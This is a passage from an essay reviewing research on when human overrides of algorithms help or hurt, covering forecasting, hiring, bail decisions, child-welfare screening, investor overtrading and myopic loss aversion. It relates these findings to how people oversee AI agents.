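Human overrides are easier to evaluate in demand forecasting, because a company can later compare its actual sales with both the computer's forecast and the version a person adjusted. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three companies other than a retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

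Most of the improvement in accuracy came from large adjustments. Small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced accuracy, and a fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), found that they often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people tend to make a large change only when they have solid information about a coming event, because they will have to answer for the change if it goes wrong. Many small changes were apparently made to show that the forecaster was doing the job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, because people later tire and feel they have done enough.

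The direction of an adjustment mattered even more than its size. Over a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attributed to optimism about promotions and price cuts. Banning upward adjustments and keeping downward ones would have raised the improvement from 3.6 points to more than 20. The upward adjustments therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the downward ones.

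At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a product from selling out, which is deliberately more than expected sales. Their overrides looked like mistakes partly because the researchers judged them against a different goal. The same could happen when a user redirects an AI agent for a reason that the test of success leaves out.

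More recent evidence is less favourable to the forecasters. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The paper found little sign that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

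A small adjustment to a forecast can do only a small amount of damage, but the same isn't true of small interventions in an AI agent's work. A one-line warning was enough to make MiniMax-M2.1 abandon answers it would have got right.

### Whether people who override more do worse

The car-parts experiment varied whether the buyers' overrides took effect, so it can't show the effect of overriding less often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, came closer to testing frequency by comparing managers who overruled the same system at different rates. Fifteen companies had introduced a test that rated applicants for a low-skilled service job as green, yellow or red. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions that their applicants and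 vacancies allowed.

The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, although the companies had paid for weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter. But stays were 6% to 7% shorter among people hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation, or roughly ten percentage points, above average. If managers made exceptions only when they had good information, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Their hires left sooner, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error.

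Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on. Managers did not seem to be trading long service for productivity, since the hires of managers who made more exceptions had no higher output per hour.

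The managers' exception rates were not random, however, and the data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, hiring a yellow applicant would wrongly count as an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. The correlation still does not show that a limit on exceptions would help, because a manager told to make half as many might give up the good ones.

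Bail judges who override an algorithm equally often can get very different results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

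A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whatever her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so other judges had released similar defendants. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released everyone below a given score.

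By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data, so a cap on overrides would have restricted both groups alike. The court also could not easily have let only the better judges override, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably.

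| People | How often they overrode | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Car-parts buyers | 71% of recommendations | Stores that followed overrides and stores that ignored them |
| Fashion managers | About 7% of products, counted by country | Products with overrides allowed and blocked |
| Demand forecasters | 75% of forecasts | Each adjusted forecast and the original |
| Hiring managers | 22% of possible exceptions | Managers with higher and lower exception rates |
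| Bail judges | 18% of cases | Each judge and the algorithm at the same release rate |

All five studies measured how often people overrode the machine, but only the hiring study examined how results varied with that rate. The rate is also a poor guide to results across different settings. Forecasters who changed three-quarters of their forecasts improved them slightly, while judges who changed fewer than a fifth of decisions made them worse.

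### What the overseer has to know

An override can improve on a system's decision if the person has *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the system did not use. The car-parts buyers had it for new products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe another example at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where the software that recommends box sizes doesn't account for whether an item folds or compresses, so packers can fit some orders into smaller boxes. An override can also reflect a different goal, since other packers may choose larger boxes to save themselves effort.

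Having more information than an algorithm is not enough to override it well. Every judge in the bail study received a report containing details that the algorithm left out, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's notes. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the risk factors that the officer had flagged. In a survey, they also said that race and other demographic factors mattered more to them than the better judges did, who put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since they could not observe the judges' reasoning directly.

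A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test of whether people notice that a system is wrong. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For more than a year, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

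Screeners overrode the software more often when its score was wrong. The software flagged the highest-risk cases, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They left 34% of all flagged cases uninvestigated, and 43% of those flagged in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Families in the underestimated cases were also more likely to need help. More than half of the investigations in these cases led to services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in the same range.

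The screeners heard the call, could look up the family's records and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this probably explains the result, though they could not test it. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from the algorithm's own corrected output, so the study largely shows that people could recover the score the software would have given with the right inputs. A screener who ignored the score and read the records would have passed the same test. But decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so screeners as a group were not ignoring it. They also accepted 57% of the mistaken flags, although some of those families may have warranted a visit for other reasons.

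Laws that require human oversight often assume that people can do what these screeners did. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that most research suggests people cannot, and that the policies create a false sense of security. It proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The bail study supports this concern, because most of the judges made decisions worse. The hotline is an exception to the paper's general conclusion, and it suggests that an agency would need to show that its staff have an independent view of the case and the skill to use it.

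### Overriding one step of a plan

Most of these overrides replaced a single decision, such as a price or a hire. An agent's decisions depend on one another, so a sensible override of one step can ruin an otherwise sound plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this with an adherence level, the probability that a person follows the algorithm's recommendation at any given step instead of their usual practice. They prove that even rare departures can make the result far worse than following either the algorithm's plan or the person's usual practice throughout.

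The database migration described earlier can illustrate why. Suppose the agent's plan has two steps, removing the old library and installing the new one, and that completing both is worth 10. The developer's usual practice is to patch the old library, which is worth 6. If she follows the plan at the first step and overrides it at the second, she has removed the old library without replacing it, at a cost of 100. If she patches at the first step, the result is 6 whatever happens next. The average result is

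θ² × 10 − θ(1 − θ) × 100 + (1 − θ) × 6

If she always follows the plan, she gets 10, and if she never does, she gets 6. If she follows it 90% of the time, she gets 8.1 − 9 + 0.6, or about −0.3.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that designers should choose recommendations to suit how often people will follow them. In the example, patching would be the better recommendation for a developer who overrides one step in ten. But the example assumes she overrides at random. A developer who knew that the first step committed her to the second would do much better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show, with other examples, that mixing human and machine decisions can beat either alone.

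### People and agents in a negotiation

In one experiment, people preferred an AI system that left them the final say, but groups did best when they could hand over the decision entirely. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player valued coloured chips differently and tried to gain by trading them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own move, and a delegate made a move that the player could not veto. Players decided at every turn whether to use the help.

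In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain. Access to the AI delegate added 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the adviser. Yet 44% of participants said afterwards that they would choose the adviser in a future game, and 19% the delegate. Zhu and colleagues think the best explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that eases when people can modify the output.

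The preference is clear, but the evidence that the delegate improved results is weak. The gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The comparison was also with groups from the earlier study rather than with players randomly assigned to play without AI. And the model took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice in the adviser and coach games.

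Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players ignored or weakened good suggestions. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers, and 29% of those who asked changed the offer it suggested, more often to a smaller trade than a larger one. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after the coach commented on it. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original choice 96% of the time.

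These edits can't explain most of the delegate's advantage. Completed trades that began with the adviser's help created almost as much value as those the delegate proposed (3.20 against 3.29). The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without any AI, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, but acknowledge that better negotiators may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was to give up control.

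Players also had little private information to contribute, because each chip in the game had a fixed value that the software could take into account. A real negotiator may know that a modest, even-handed offer will preserve a relationship, but the game did not count that as a benefit. People can help much more when they have information that an agent needs, as the simulated user did when HiSentinel could pause a coding agent to ask questions. But HiSentinel controlled the timing of the questions, so the result shows that the user's knowledge was valuable without showing whether people would choose the right moments to offer it.

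Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate announces each trade and completes it after a short delay unless the user cancels. This might give people enough control to be willing to delegate, but the researchers have not tested it. They also warn that users who feel they must check every trade would lose some of the benefit.

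## Why investors who trade more earn less

The hiring study compared people who act more often with people who act less. Brokerage records allow the same comparison on a far larger scale, because some households almost never trade their shares and others replace the whole portfolio more than twice a year. *Turnover* is the fraction of a portfolio that an investor sells and replaces over a given period. A household that starts the year with $10,000 in shares, sells $7,500 of them and buys others with the proceeds has a turnover of 75%. *Overtrading* is making trades whose expected benefit is less than their cost.

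*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined the shareholdings of 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year over this period. The average household earned 16.4% and turned over 75% of its portfolio each year. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%, while the fifth that traded least earned 18.5%.

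### The cost of acting and the cost of choosing badly

Investors can lose by trading because each trade costs money or because they choose the wrong shares. To separate the two, Barber and Odean calculated a *gross* return, which ignores trading costs, and a *net* return, which subtracts them. The costs were the broker's commission and the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which she could sell it at the same moment. Buying a share and later selling it cost about 4% of its value on average. Large trades cost proportionally less, so the average cost per dollar traded was about 2.4%. The yearly loss to costs is roughly

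turnover × cost of buying and selling

For all the households' money combined, that is 73% × 2.4%, or about 1.7 percentage points. The actual difference between their gross return (18.2%) and net return (16.7%) was 1.5 points.

Barber and Odean also calculated what each household would have earned if it had kept its start-of-year portfolio for the whole year.

| Households, by how much they traded | Monthly turnover | Gross monthly return | Net monthly return | Gain or loss from trading, before costs | Gain or loss from trading, after costs |
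|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active fifth | 0.19% | 1.48% | 1.47% | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Second | 1.24% | 1.47% | 1.41% | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Third | 2.89% | 1.49% | 1.36% | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Fourth | 5.98% | 1.51% | 1.27% | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Most active fifth | 21.49% | 1.55% | 1.01% | −0.10 | −0.59 |

The last two columns show, in percentage points a month, how each group's returns compared with what its portfolios would have earned without trading. Trading cost the most active households 0.59 points a month, or about seven points a year. Only 0.10 points of that loss came from poor selection, and trading costs made up the other five-sixths. For the average household, trading costs made up three-quarters of the loss.

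The most active households' choice of shares looks worse when compared with shares of similar risk. These households favoured small companies and shares that swing more than the market, which should have earned them more in those years. They fell short of the comparison by 0.86 percentage points a month, including 0.36 points before trading costs. The 0.36 is less certain, since a gap of this size could be due to chance.

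*Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (Odean, 1999) provides stronger evidence of poor selection. It compared the shares that customers bought with the shares they sold in 10,000 accounts at a discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Over the year after a trade, the shares they bought returned 5.7% and the shares they sold returned 9.0%, so the average switch lost 3.3 points before trading costs. Those costs averaged 5.9% per switch, which brought the total loss to about nine points.

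People also sell shares to raise cash, cut their tax or reduce their risk. Odean tried to exclude these motives by looking only at cases where the customer sold an entire holding at a profit and bought shares in a company of similar or smaller size within three weeks. In these cases, the gap between sales and purchases widened to 5.8 points.

Among the 10% of customers who traded most, the shares they bought trailed the shares they sold by 2.7 percentage points over the following year, compared with 4.3 points for everyone else. Odean thinks frequent traders may be better at picking shares, but he notes that they also hold shares briefly, so the periods after a purchase and after a sale overlap and the returns look more alike. If frequent traders choose no worse than others, they lose more because they pay for more trades.

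### Every trade in Taiwan

Customers of a single broker may not be typical. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, while institutions gained 1.5 points. Virtually all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately rather than wait for someone to accept.

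The Taiwanese records also show that a few people can trade very often and profit. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) studied day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day, from 1992 to 2006. About 450,000 people traded this way in an average year. To separate skill from luck, they ranked traders by one year's results and then measured the next year's. The top 500 went on to earn 0.38% a day after costs. Traders who had lost money went on to lose 0.29% a day, of which 0.12 percentage points came from bad choices and the rest from costs. Fewer than 1% of day traders could be expected to make money after costs.

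The successful investors did best in shares that are hard to value and around earnings announcements, where good information is worth most. They also concentrated on a few companies. The car-parts buyers had a similar advantage with new products.

### Overconfidence and rival explanations

Economists usually blame overtrading on investors' overconfidence in the precision of their own information. If investors were rational, those who traded more would earn gross returns high enough to cover their extra costs, so net returns would be about equal. Overconfident investors would trade even when their information was worth less than the cost of acting on it, so those who traded more would have lower net returns. Barber and Odean's table fits the overconfidence explanation much better.

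More direct evidence links overconfidence to trading. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study that matched investors' survey answers to their trading records and found that those who scored higher on some measures of overconfidence traded more. Men, who tend to be more overconfident than women about finance, trade more and lose more from trading. In laboratory markets, people who overestimated the accuracy of their knowledge also traded more.

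The customers Odean studied did worse than chance before costs. Overrating good information cannot explain this, because even an investor with worthless information should do no worse than chance before costs. Odean concludes that the customers misread information that had some predictive value. An overseer can make the same mistake if she takes tests that fail during a normal database migration as evidence that the plan is wrong.

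Some people also trade for fun. Trading on the Taiwan Stock Exchange fell by about a quarter when the government introduced a national lottery. German investors who said they enjoyed gambling had twice the turnover of their peers, and Finnish investors with more speeding tickets traded more. Overconfidence is especially unlikely to explain the lottery result, because a lottery gives nobody a reason to doubt their judgement of shares. However, Barber and Odean also looked at 2,333 households that kept at least half of their wealth in shares at the broker. These households should have traded less if people mostly traded small sums for entertainment, but their turnover was also 75% and their returns were similar. Barber and Odean think that most overtraders are overconfident and that some also enjoy trading.

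People may also trade to find out whether they are any good, accepting early losses while they learn. *Learning Fast or Slow* tested this on the Taiwanese day traders. More than three-quarters quit within two years, and those who lost money were more likely to quit, so some learning took place. But day traders as a group lost money in each of the 15 years, so trying it is a bad bet for anyone without a special reason to expect success. Past losses also rarely stopped experienced traders. Among people who had day-traded on at least 50 days, 95.3% of those with past losses day-traded again within a year, compared with 96.4% of those with past profits.

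Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023), in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, dispute that the most active households were making a mistake. They object that Barber and Odean's data come from one broker, include too many households in the western states and predate automated trading. They mainly argue that households also trade to limit risk and keep their spending steady, and that returns don't measure these benefits. They report that a model of rational households with trading costs reproduces the low net returns of the most active households, and that adding irrational beliefs barely improves the model.

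The modelling evidence is mixed, however. An earlier version by Bonaparte and Cooper, which accompanied the letter, could not reproduce the pattern with either rational or overconfident households. The complaint about relying on a single broker does not apply to Taiwan's complete records. When Odean excluded most trades made to raise cash or reduce risk, the results got worse, although they should have improved if those trades explained the poor results.

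### When trading became cheap

If costs explain most of the loss, cheaper trading should remove most of it. In 2019, the online broker eToro dropped a fee of 0.8% on some share trades in some countries, so researchers could compare the affected trades and users with the rest. Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) report that users made over 30% more trades and spread their money over more companies. The extra trades did not change their returns before fees, so removing the fee significantly improved their returns after fees.

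A tax cut in Taiwan led day traders to trade more and earn less. In April 2017, the government cut its tax on day trades from 0.3% to 0.15% of the amount sold. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes a study by Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin of 14,000 day-trading accounts. Day-trading volume in these accounts rose by 30%. If the investors had traded as before, the tax saving would have raised their average portfolio return by more than 1%, but returns fell by 0.8%. The least sophisticated investors' annual losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios to about 9%.

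Much of the damage occurred because investors with the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their trading by 45%, twice as much as those with the largest accounts. Suppose a trader loses 40 cents on every $100 she trades, and a tax cut reduces the loss to 30 cents. If she then trades $145 for every $100 she traded before, she loses 43.5 cents instead of 40.

The trades also got worse. Net returns improved by only 0.10% of each dollar traded, so about a third of the tax saving disappeared. After the tax cut, day traders placed more orders at round-number prices and were more likely to leave an order unattended. *Essays in Financial Economics* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on the same reform, attributes the decline to less attentive decisions and suggests that costs had kept traders disciplined. Something similar could happen if a developer can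 stop her agent with one click, though neither study tested anything like that.

Differences in trading costs help reconcile the two results. eToro removed its fee on the trades studied, while Taiwanese day traders still paid brokers' commissions and half the tax on every extra trade. The eToro users were also a broader group, and some of their additional trades reduced risk. According to Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, while eToro still charged the fee, its more active users earned higher returns than others before costs, but the most active lost money after costs.

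Commission-free trading still costs investors money. InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* reports an experiment in which professors placed the same trades at the same time with five commission-free brokers and got different prices. The $34 billion is an estimate of what investors would save each year if the best of the five brokers, instead of the fourth best, handled their orders. None of these studies of cheaper trading settles what happens with options, which are riskier contracts whose value depends on the price of a share. Retail investors traded about $650 billion of them in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

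### How far the analogy with oversight holds

The argument from investors to overseers has four premises: every action has a downside, the evidence for it is weak, the person acting overrates that evidence, and feedback is too noisy for her to notice the mistake. If all four hold, she will get worse results than if she had acted less often.

Interventions can do harm, since random rollbacks lowered an agent's success rate, but the harm is less regular than a commission. An investor pays a commission on every trade, even when she replaces a share that was about to collapse. An overseer who stops a run that was going to fail may lose only her time.

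Investors' signals are weak partly because other investors have seen them too. Investors who learn that a company is doing well buy its shares, and the price rises until the news is no longer worth much to the next buyer. By contrast, a warning that an AI agent is about to delete the wrong folder is just as useful to an overseer after ten people have seen it. Overseers can therefore have much better signals than investors, although correctly predicting a failure doesn't mean that intervening will help.

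It is much less clear whether overseers overrate their signals. Overconfidence could explain the hiring managers' poor exceptions, but so could bias. The people who missed silent defects in an agent's code judged their own success poorly, but they accepted the work too readily, a fault that would make an overseer intervene too rarely. Overconfidence leads investors to trade because trading means backing their own opinion against the market's. But an overseer who is unsure of herself can let the agent continue, and one who is overconfident about the agent will do the same.

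Investors and overseers both get noisy feedback. After costs, 43% of Barber and Odean's households beat the market on average, and a quarter beat it by more than six percentage points a year, so a household whose trading habits lowered its returns could easily have had encouraging results. An investor can at least look up how her old shares performed after she sold them, while an overseer can't look up how an abandoned run would have ended. Clearer feedback might still not be enough, since many of the Taiwanese day traders kept trading despite long records of losses.

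### What doing nothing earns

Trading differs most from oversight in what happens when nobody acts. An investor who leaves a broad portfolio alone can expect roughly the market's return. Barber and Odean's least active households earned slightly more than that, and an index fund that held the market's largest companies earned 17.8% a year, compared with 17.9% for the market. Households underperformed their benchmarks by about as much in the 20 months when the market fell, so the result did not depend on rising prices.

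Even an investor who knows nothing about shares can leave a portfolio alone and expect it to do about as well as any other. A faulty AI agent left alone may fail at most of its tasks, and HiSentinel's frequent corrections helped an agent like this. The households in Barber and Odean's study had no comparable failures for their trades to fix. They could expect to gain little by switching shares, and each switch was certain to cost them money.

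The trading evidence is therefore most relevant to agents that already do well unaided. Even with those agents, not intervening is riskier than it is for an investor. A portfolio left alone can lose no more than the money in it, and its owner can limit the damage from any one company by investing in many. An agent with permission to delete files or send payments can do harm well beyond its task, and may do more the longer nobody stops it.

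## Frequent checking and reactions to attention shocks

An overseer who rarely intervenes may still want to check often, in case the agent starts to do damage. But if the agent's performance fluctuates, she will see more setbacks when she checks more often, even if it is doing as well overall as before, and some will tempt her to intervene.

### How checking makes a good investment look bad

Suppose a fund returns 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. Assume that its returns follow a normal distribution and that one period's return does not affect the next. Over t years, the average return is 7t per cent and the standard deviation is 15√t per cent. As the period gets shorter, the average return shrinks faster than the fluctuations do, and the chance of seeing a loss rises:

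P(loss) = Φ(−7t / 15√t) = Φ(−0.467 × √t)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. t is 1 for yearly checks, 1/12 for monthly checks, and 1/252 for daily checks, since markets open on about 252 days a year.

| How often the investor checks | Chance that a check shows a loss | Losses seen in an average year | Total gains seen divided by total losses seen |
|---|---|---|---|
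| Yearly | 32% | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Monthly | 45% | 5 | 1.4 |
| Daily | 49% | 123 | 1.1 |

The last column matters to an investor who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If she checks yearly, she sees 3.2 times as much gain as loss, so she enjoys owning the fund. With monthly checks the ratio is only 1.4, and she would feel better holding cash, even though her money in the fund grows the same way either way.

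The investor loses nothing by checking until she acts on what she sees. If she sells the first time she sees a loss, she has a 32% chance of selling at the end of the first year if she checks yearly, but she will almost certainly sell before then if she checks monthly. A developer who stops a database migration at the first failing test has a similar problem. However, the developer's checks can also reveal a real fault, which the investor's cannot, because the fund's average return never changes in this example. Frequent checking therefore does harm only if the overseer mistakes ordinary fluctuation for a fault and acts on the mistake.

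### Myopic loss aversion

Economists call the investor's problem *myopic loss aversion*, which means being more sensitive to losses than to gains and evaluating results often. In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors who got the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money.

*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) is the most widely copied test. Participants played nine rounds of a gamble and received a new sum of money for each. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so the average profit was a sixth of the bet. One group bet and saw the result round by round. The other group chose one bet to use in each of the next three rounds, then saw the three results together. A single round loses money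 67% of the time, but a block of three loses money only 30% of the time because one win more than covers two losses. The group that saw three results together bet 33% more on average.

Loss aversion may not be why people bet more in blocks of three. Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and Tomás (2015), in *Some (Mis)facts about Myopic Loss Aversion*, prove that an ordinary risk-averse person, who cares only about how much money she ends up with, would also do so. When they fitted both explanations to data from 249 participants, myopic loss aversion accounted for roughly a third of decisions in most versions of the analysis. But their model still assumes that people judge each round, or each block, separately from the rest of the game. This myopia is the part of the original explanation that depends on how often people look.

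Professional traders showed the same pattern. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, invited currency traders to test a new trading platform for two weeks without telling them it was an experiment. Half could see the price of a fund change every second, and half saw it only every four hours. Both groups could trade at any time. Over the last fifth of the experiment, the traders who saw prices less often held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, and the others held 27.4%. By the end, those who saw prices less often had earned 53% more. Years of trading experience made no clear difference.

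The higher profits depended on the fund rising. Larson and colleagues designed it to rise by making every upward movement slightly larger than the matching downward one, and an exceptional week pushed its average return to 236%. Traders who held more of it were likely to earn more, but they would have lost more in a falling market. The effect also appeared only towards the end, once traders had had time to learn that the fund tended to rise. The analysis covered only about 150 of the 342 people who registered, because many never logged in or never traded.

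### When the effect disappears

A longer and more realistic experiment found no detectable effect of how often people looked at their returns. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds for a year. They paid half the participants to look at their returns every week and the other half to look every six months. The weekly group logged in 61 times on average and the six-month group 18 times, but both put almost exactly the same share of their money into equities. The results ruled out an increase of more than 3.6 percentage points in that share from looking less often. The 2008 crash came during the year, but nearly everyone had made their first choices by the end of July, before the worst of it.

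Beshears and colleagues then ran a second experiment to find out why. They reproduced the original result with the original gamble. The effect vanished when they scaled the returns down to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, which is closer to how share prices move. It also vanished, even with the original gamble, when participants saw their results once a week for three weeks instead of straight after betting.

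Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, dispute the first of these findings. They argue that most earlier experiments, including the second one by Beshears and colleagues, had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. They ran six versions of the game with a total of 2,245 students, and in every version students took more risk when they received feedback and made decisions less often. The difference was 12 percentage points in the most realistic version, which had the smaller returns, 30 rounds and winnings that carried over from round to round.

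But their students typically finished in ten minutes, so the experiment does not test results that arrive days apart. The effect seems reliable when people get results and make decisions in quick succession, but doubtful when they have a week in between. Although nobody in these experiments was supervising anything, a developer watching a half-hour run is closer to the first situation, and a manager reading an agent's weekly report is closer to the second.

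### Looking often or deciding often

Most of these experiments changed two things at once, because participants who saw results less often also had fewer chances to change their bets. If the harm comes from seeing setbacks, an overseer should check less often, but if it comes from having constant opportunities to act, she can check as often as she likes, provided she decides whether to intervene only at set points.

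In *Myopic Loss Aversion*, Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004) separated the effect of seeing results often from the effect of deciding often by adding a third group to the original game. Its members saw the result of every round but had to fix their bets for three rounds. They bet 61% of their money. People who saw results and decided every round bet 60%, while those who did both every three rounds bet 71%. Seeing every result was therefore enough to make people more cautious. The experiment had only 135 participants, and Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that another team obtained the opposite result with a game in which winnings carried over.

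*Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) also attributes the effect to how often people could make decisions. It reports two studies that varied feedback and decisions independently, with much greater statistical power than earlier work. The results from the traders studied by Larson and colleagues seem to contradict this, because both groups could trade whenever they wanted and differed only in how often they saw new prices. But a trader who sees no new price for four hours has little reason to reconsider, so slower information may also have led to fewer decisions. The 2026 result is the better evidence for now, and it favours separating checks from decisions over reducing the number of checks.

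The experiments so far mostly measured how much risk people took, which is only loosely related to how often an overseer would intervene. Trading is more closely related. In *Through the Lens*, Strucks (2025) found in online experiments for his dissertation that charts of short-term price movements led people to trade in reaction to those movements and hurt their investment performance.

### Attention shocks in the stock market

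An *attention shock* is a sudden event, such as a headline, a notification or a recent failure, that draws more attention than the information in it warrants. Unlike regular checks, which are predictable, it can prompt people to act when they had not planned to check.

Barber and Odean, whose study of brokerage records showed the cost of frequent trading, found in *All That Glitters* (2008) that individual investors were net buyers of shares that were in the news, had unusually heavy trading or had just made an extreme one-day move. They were net buyers after sharp falls as well as sharp rises, which suggests that they were responding more to the prominence of the event than to its content. Barber and Odean's explanation is that buyers have trouble searching through thousands of shares, so they consider those that have caught their attention, while sellers usually consider only the few they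 own.

Users of the trading app Robinhood reacted even more strongly, according to *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022). On average, the shares they bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse than similar shares over the next 20 trading days, partly because a crowd of buyers pushes up the price, which later falls back. An overseer who reacts to a striking event does not have this problem, because her attention does not make the agent's work more expensive.

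A notification can change behaviour even when it contains only public information. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) studied a broker that sent its customers standard push messages about shares. Customers who received a message about a share took more risk when they traded it than comparable customers did, mainly by trading with more borrowed money.

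Push messages made people bolder here, whereas in myopic loss aversion frequent feedback made them more cautious. Attention may make people more likely to take whatever action is in front of them, without favouring caution or boldness. For a trader reading a message about a share, that action is a trade, and for an overseer looking at a failed test, it could be stopping the agent. How people respond to routine alarms is a separate question, because those alarms stop being surprising.

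### Experts after a bad outcome

Training does not prevent people from overreacting to a recent failure. Warfarin reduces blood clotting, which helps prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) identified 530 Ontario doctors who had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a major bleed, and compared how each doctor treated other patients in the 90 days before and after. The odds that these other patients received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed, though the confidence interval just included no change.

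Two further comparisons support this result. The doctors did not change how they prescribed an unrelated heart drug, so they had not become more reluctant to prescribe in general. And when a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, doctors did not become significantly more likely to prescribe it to others. A doctor learning about the drug from experience should have taken both the bleeds and the strokes into account. Only the bleeds changed how doctors treated later patients, possibly because a bleed followed from something the doctor had done rather than from a failure to act.

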